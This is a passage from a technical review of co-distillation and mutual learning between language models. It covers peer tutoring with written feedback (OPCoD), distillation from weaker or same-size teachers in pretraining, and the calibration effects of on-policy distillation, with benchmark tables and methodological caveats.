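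In *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles text and images, one on text problems and the other on image problems. Each copy alternated between reinforcement learning on its own type of problem and a phase that also included on-policy distillation from the other copy. The two copies averaged 57.24% and 56.94% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 56.29% for the best model distilled from a specialist that had already finished training. Because both copies had started from the same weights, it made sense to average their final weights, which gave a single model that scored 57.71%.

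### Sharing solutions instead of probabilities

Liu, Ram and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models on mathematics problems, and compared different ways for the models to share their attempts. Sharing every attempt lowered the models' average accuracy. The best results came from giving a model the other's verified correct solution only when all of its own attempts had failed. They ran each method only once in this comparison, so small differences may not be reliable.

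### On-Policy Co-Distillation

In *Be My Tutor* (June 2026), Byeon, Jeon and colleagues proposed On-Policy Co-Distillation (OPCoD), in which the peers exchange written feedback. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on different sciences, then trained them in pairs on questions from two of those sciences.

For each question, one model, the student, writes eight attempts. The other, acting as a frozen tutor, comments on each attempt without revealing the answer. The student then computes its token probabilities for the attempt twice, once from the question alone and once with the feedback and one of its own correct attempts, if it has any. Training moves the probabilities computed without help towards those computed with it. For a question $x$, an attempt $y$, a correct attempt $s$ and feedback $f$, the loss is

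$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, s, f, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Both distributions come from the same model $\pi$, and the target stays fixed during the update. $D$ is a Jensen–Shannon divergence over the 100 most likely tokens, with all other tokens grouped into one class. The tutor affects the student only through the text of its feedback. No part of the loss pulls the two models' predictions together, so OPCoD is mutual learning in a broader sense than DML.

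Bad feedback can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Before each round of training, OPCoD therefore tests both models on validation questions and adds up how far each falls short of the better model in each science:

$$\Delta^i = \sum_{d} \frac{s_d^* - s_d^i}{s_d^*}$$

where $s_d^i$ is model $i$'s score in science $d$ and $s_d^*$ is the higher of the two scores. A model whose total exceeds 0.2 gives no feedback in that round, and its partner learns only from its own correct attempts.

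The method uses validation scores, but the published starting scores can illustrate the formula. In the materials–physics pair, the totals are 0.07 and 0.14, so both models can tutor. In each of the other two pairs, one model has a total of about 0.33 because it is weak in chemistry, so those pairs probably began with feedback in only one direction.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts per question. In both baselines, each model trains alone on the same two sciences. One baseline uses ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other uses self-distillation from the model's correct attempts.

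| Pair | Stronger in | Tested on | Start | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation | OPCoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials–physics | Materials | Materials | 65.1 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 70.5 |
| | | Physics | 48.1 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 55.3 |
| | Physics | Materials | 56.0 | 66.0 | 58.8 | 66.1 |
| | | Physics | 51.6 | 53.9 | 51.9 | 54.3 |
| Chemistry–materials | Chemistry | Chemistry | 56.3 | 62.0 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
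| | | Materials | 56.1 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 69.8 |
| | Materials | Chemistry | 37.6 | 57.3 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| | | Materials | 65.1 | 65.2 | 60.0 | 66.4 |
| Physics–chemistry | Physics | Physics | 51.6 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 54.1 |
| | | Chemistry | 37.3 | 55.4 | 56.7 | 58.9 |
| | Chemistry | Physics | 48.6 | 54.3 | 56.4 | 58.8 |
| | | Chemistry | 56.3 | 62.8 | 69.9 | 70.2 |

OPCoD improved both models in both sciences in every pair and had the highest score in all twelve rows. Self-distillation alone lowered a model's score in its stronger science in three cases. However, much of OPCoD's gain over the starting scores came from training that needs no peer. OPCoD's lead over the better baseline ranged from 0.1 to 4.0 points and was below half a point in five rows, which is too little to rely on without repeated runs. The comparison also doesn't include a model that writes feedback on its own attempts, so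 it can't show whether the feedback has to come from a different model.

Feedback lengthened the average training step in the physics–chemistry pair only slightly, from 6.25 to 6.66 minutes. OPCoD discards feedback unless the tutor first names a technical term that appears in the question. About three quarters of the feedback passed this check.

To test the rule for silencing tutors, Byeon and colleagues counted how often feedback spoiled a correct answer. Tutors that the rule would silence spoiled 6.53% of correct answers, compared with 2.77% for those it would allow. Even in their stronger science, the tutors it would silence spoiled 5.12%, compared with 3.56% for the others. These figures measure only the harm, because they don't count the wrong answers that feedback corrected. The rule also compares the models only with each other, so two models that are equally weak in a science can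 both tutor in it.

### Does a peer need to be strong?

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, studied fixed teachers in pretraining, when a language model learns from a large body of general text. Their main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. A teacher of the same size, trained on the same amount of text with a different random seed, improved the student's perplexity (the exponential of the NLL, so lower is better) by 1.0% on text similar to the training data and 3.5% on other kinds of text. Accuracy on 15 benchmarks rose by a relative 1.5%, but this could be chance, since two ordinary runs of a larger model in the same study differed by 1.7%.

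Weaker teachers could help too, provided the student gave more weight to the actual text. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 80 billion tokens, improved perplexity by 0.1% on similar text and 2.6% on other text. Very strong teachers did not always help more. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student raised benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, while one with 8 billion parameters raised it by 2.8%.

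Anil and colleagues had seen something similar in image classification. When they used a WRN-28-10 that had almost completely fitted its training data to teach a ResNet-32, the student reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100. With a different checkpoint of the teacher, the student reached 70.7%, the same as Zhang and colleagues had reported for DML.

These results suggest that peers of equal strength can teach each other something in pretraining, although Lu and Liu did not train any models together. A peer starts out much weaker than a finished teacher. In Lu and Liu's experiments, a teacher of the student's size that had seen only 10 billion tokens made the student worse on all three measures. A peer, unlike that teacher, keeps improving, but the result supports delaying the mimicry loss or giving it a low weight early on.

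The stronger objection is that training a second model of the same size roughly doubles the computation. Training one 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens instead of 50 billion lowered its perplexity on text similar to its training data by 8%, from 12.2 to 11.2, compared with 1% from a teacher of equal strength. In pretraining, mutual learning therefore makes most sense when no more text is available, when extra machines no longer speed up ordinary training, or when both models will be used.

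### Calibration and diversity

Several studies trained language models jointly but did not report their calibration (Anil et al.; Li, Feng et al.; Gu et al.; Byeon et al.). Anil et al. measured churn, but only on adverts. Liu, Ram et al. tracked entropy, which fell below the baseline for the stronger model when the peers shared every attempt. But we cannot tell from entropy alone whether a model's confidence is justified. Calibration results for image classifiers cannot substitute for measurements on language models.

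Gu and colleagues measured how alike their peers were by the overlap between the two models' most likely tokens. The overlap stayed above 0.90 throughout joint training but fell steadily when the models trained separately. In a separate test with a fixed teacher, students that overlapped more with the teacher gained more from it. They point out that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because identical models cannot learn from each other. They did not test whether the remaining differences between the peers made an average of their predictions more accurate or better calibrated.

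Studies of one-way distillation do measure calibration, with mixed results. Anshumann and colleagues found little room for improvement in pretraining. Their students had an ECE of 0.7% after learning from a full teacher distribution, while the model trained without a teacher had an ECE of 1.2% in one table and 0.4% in another. On-policy distillation after pretraining may be riskier. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it improves accuracy but leaves models severely overconfident, because the teacher's predictions rely on information the student won't have when it is deployed. OPCoD's targets also depend on such information (the tutor's feedback and a correct attempt), so OPCoD could cause the same problem.
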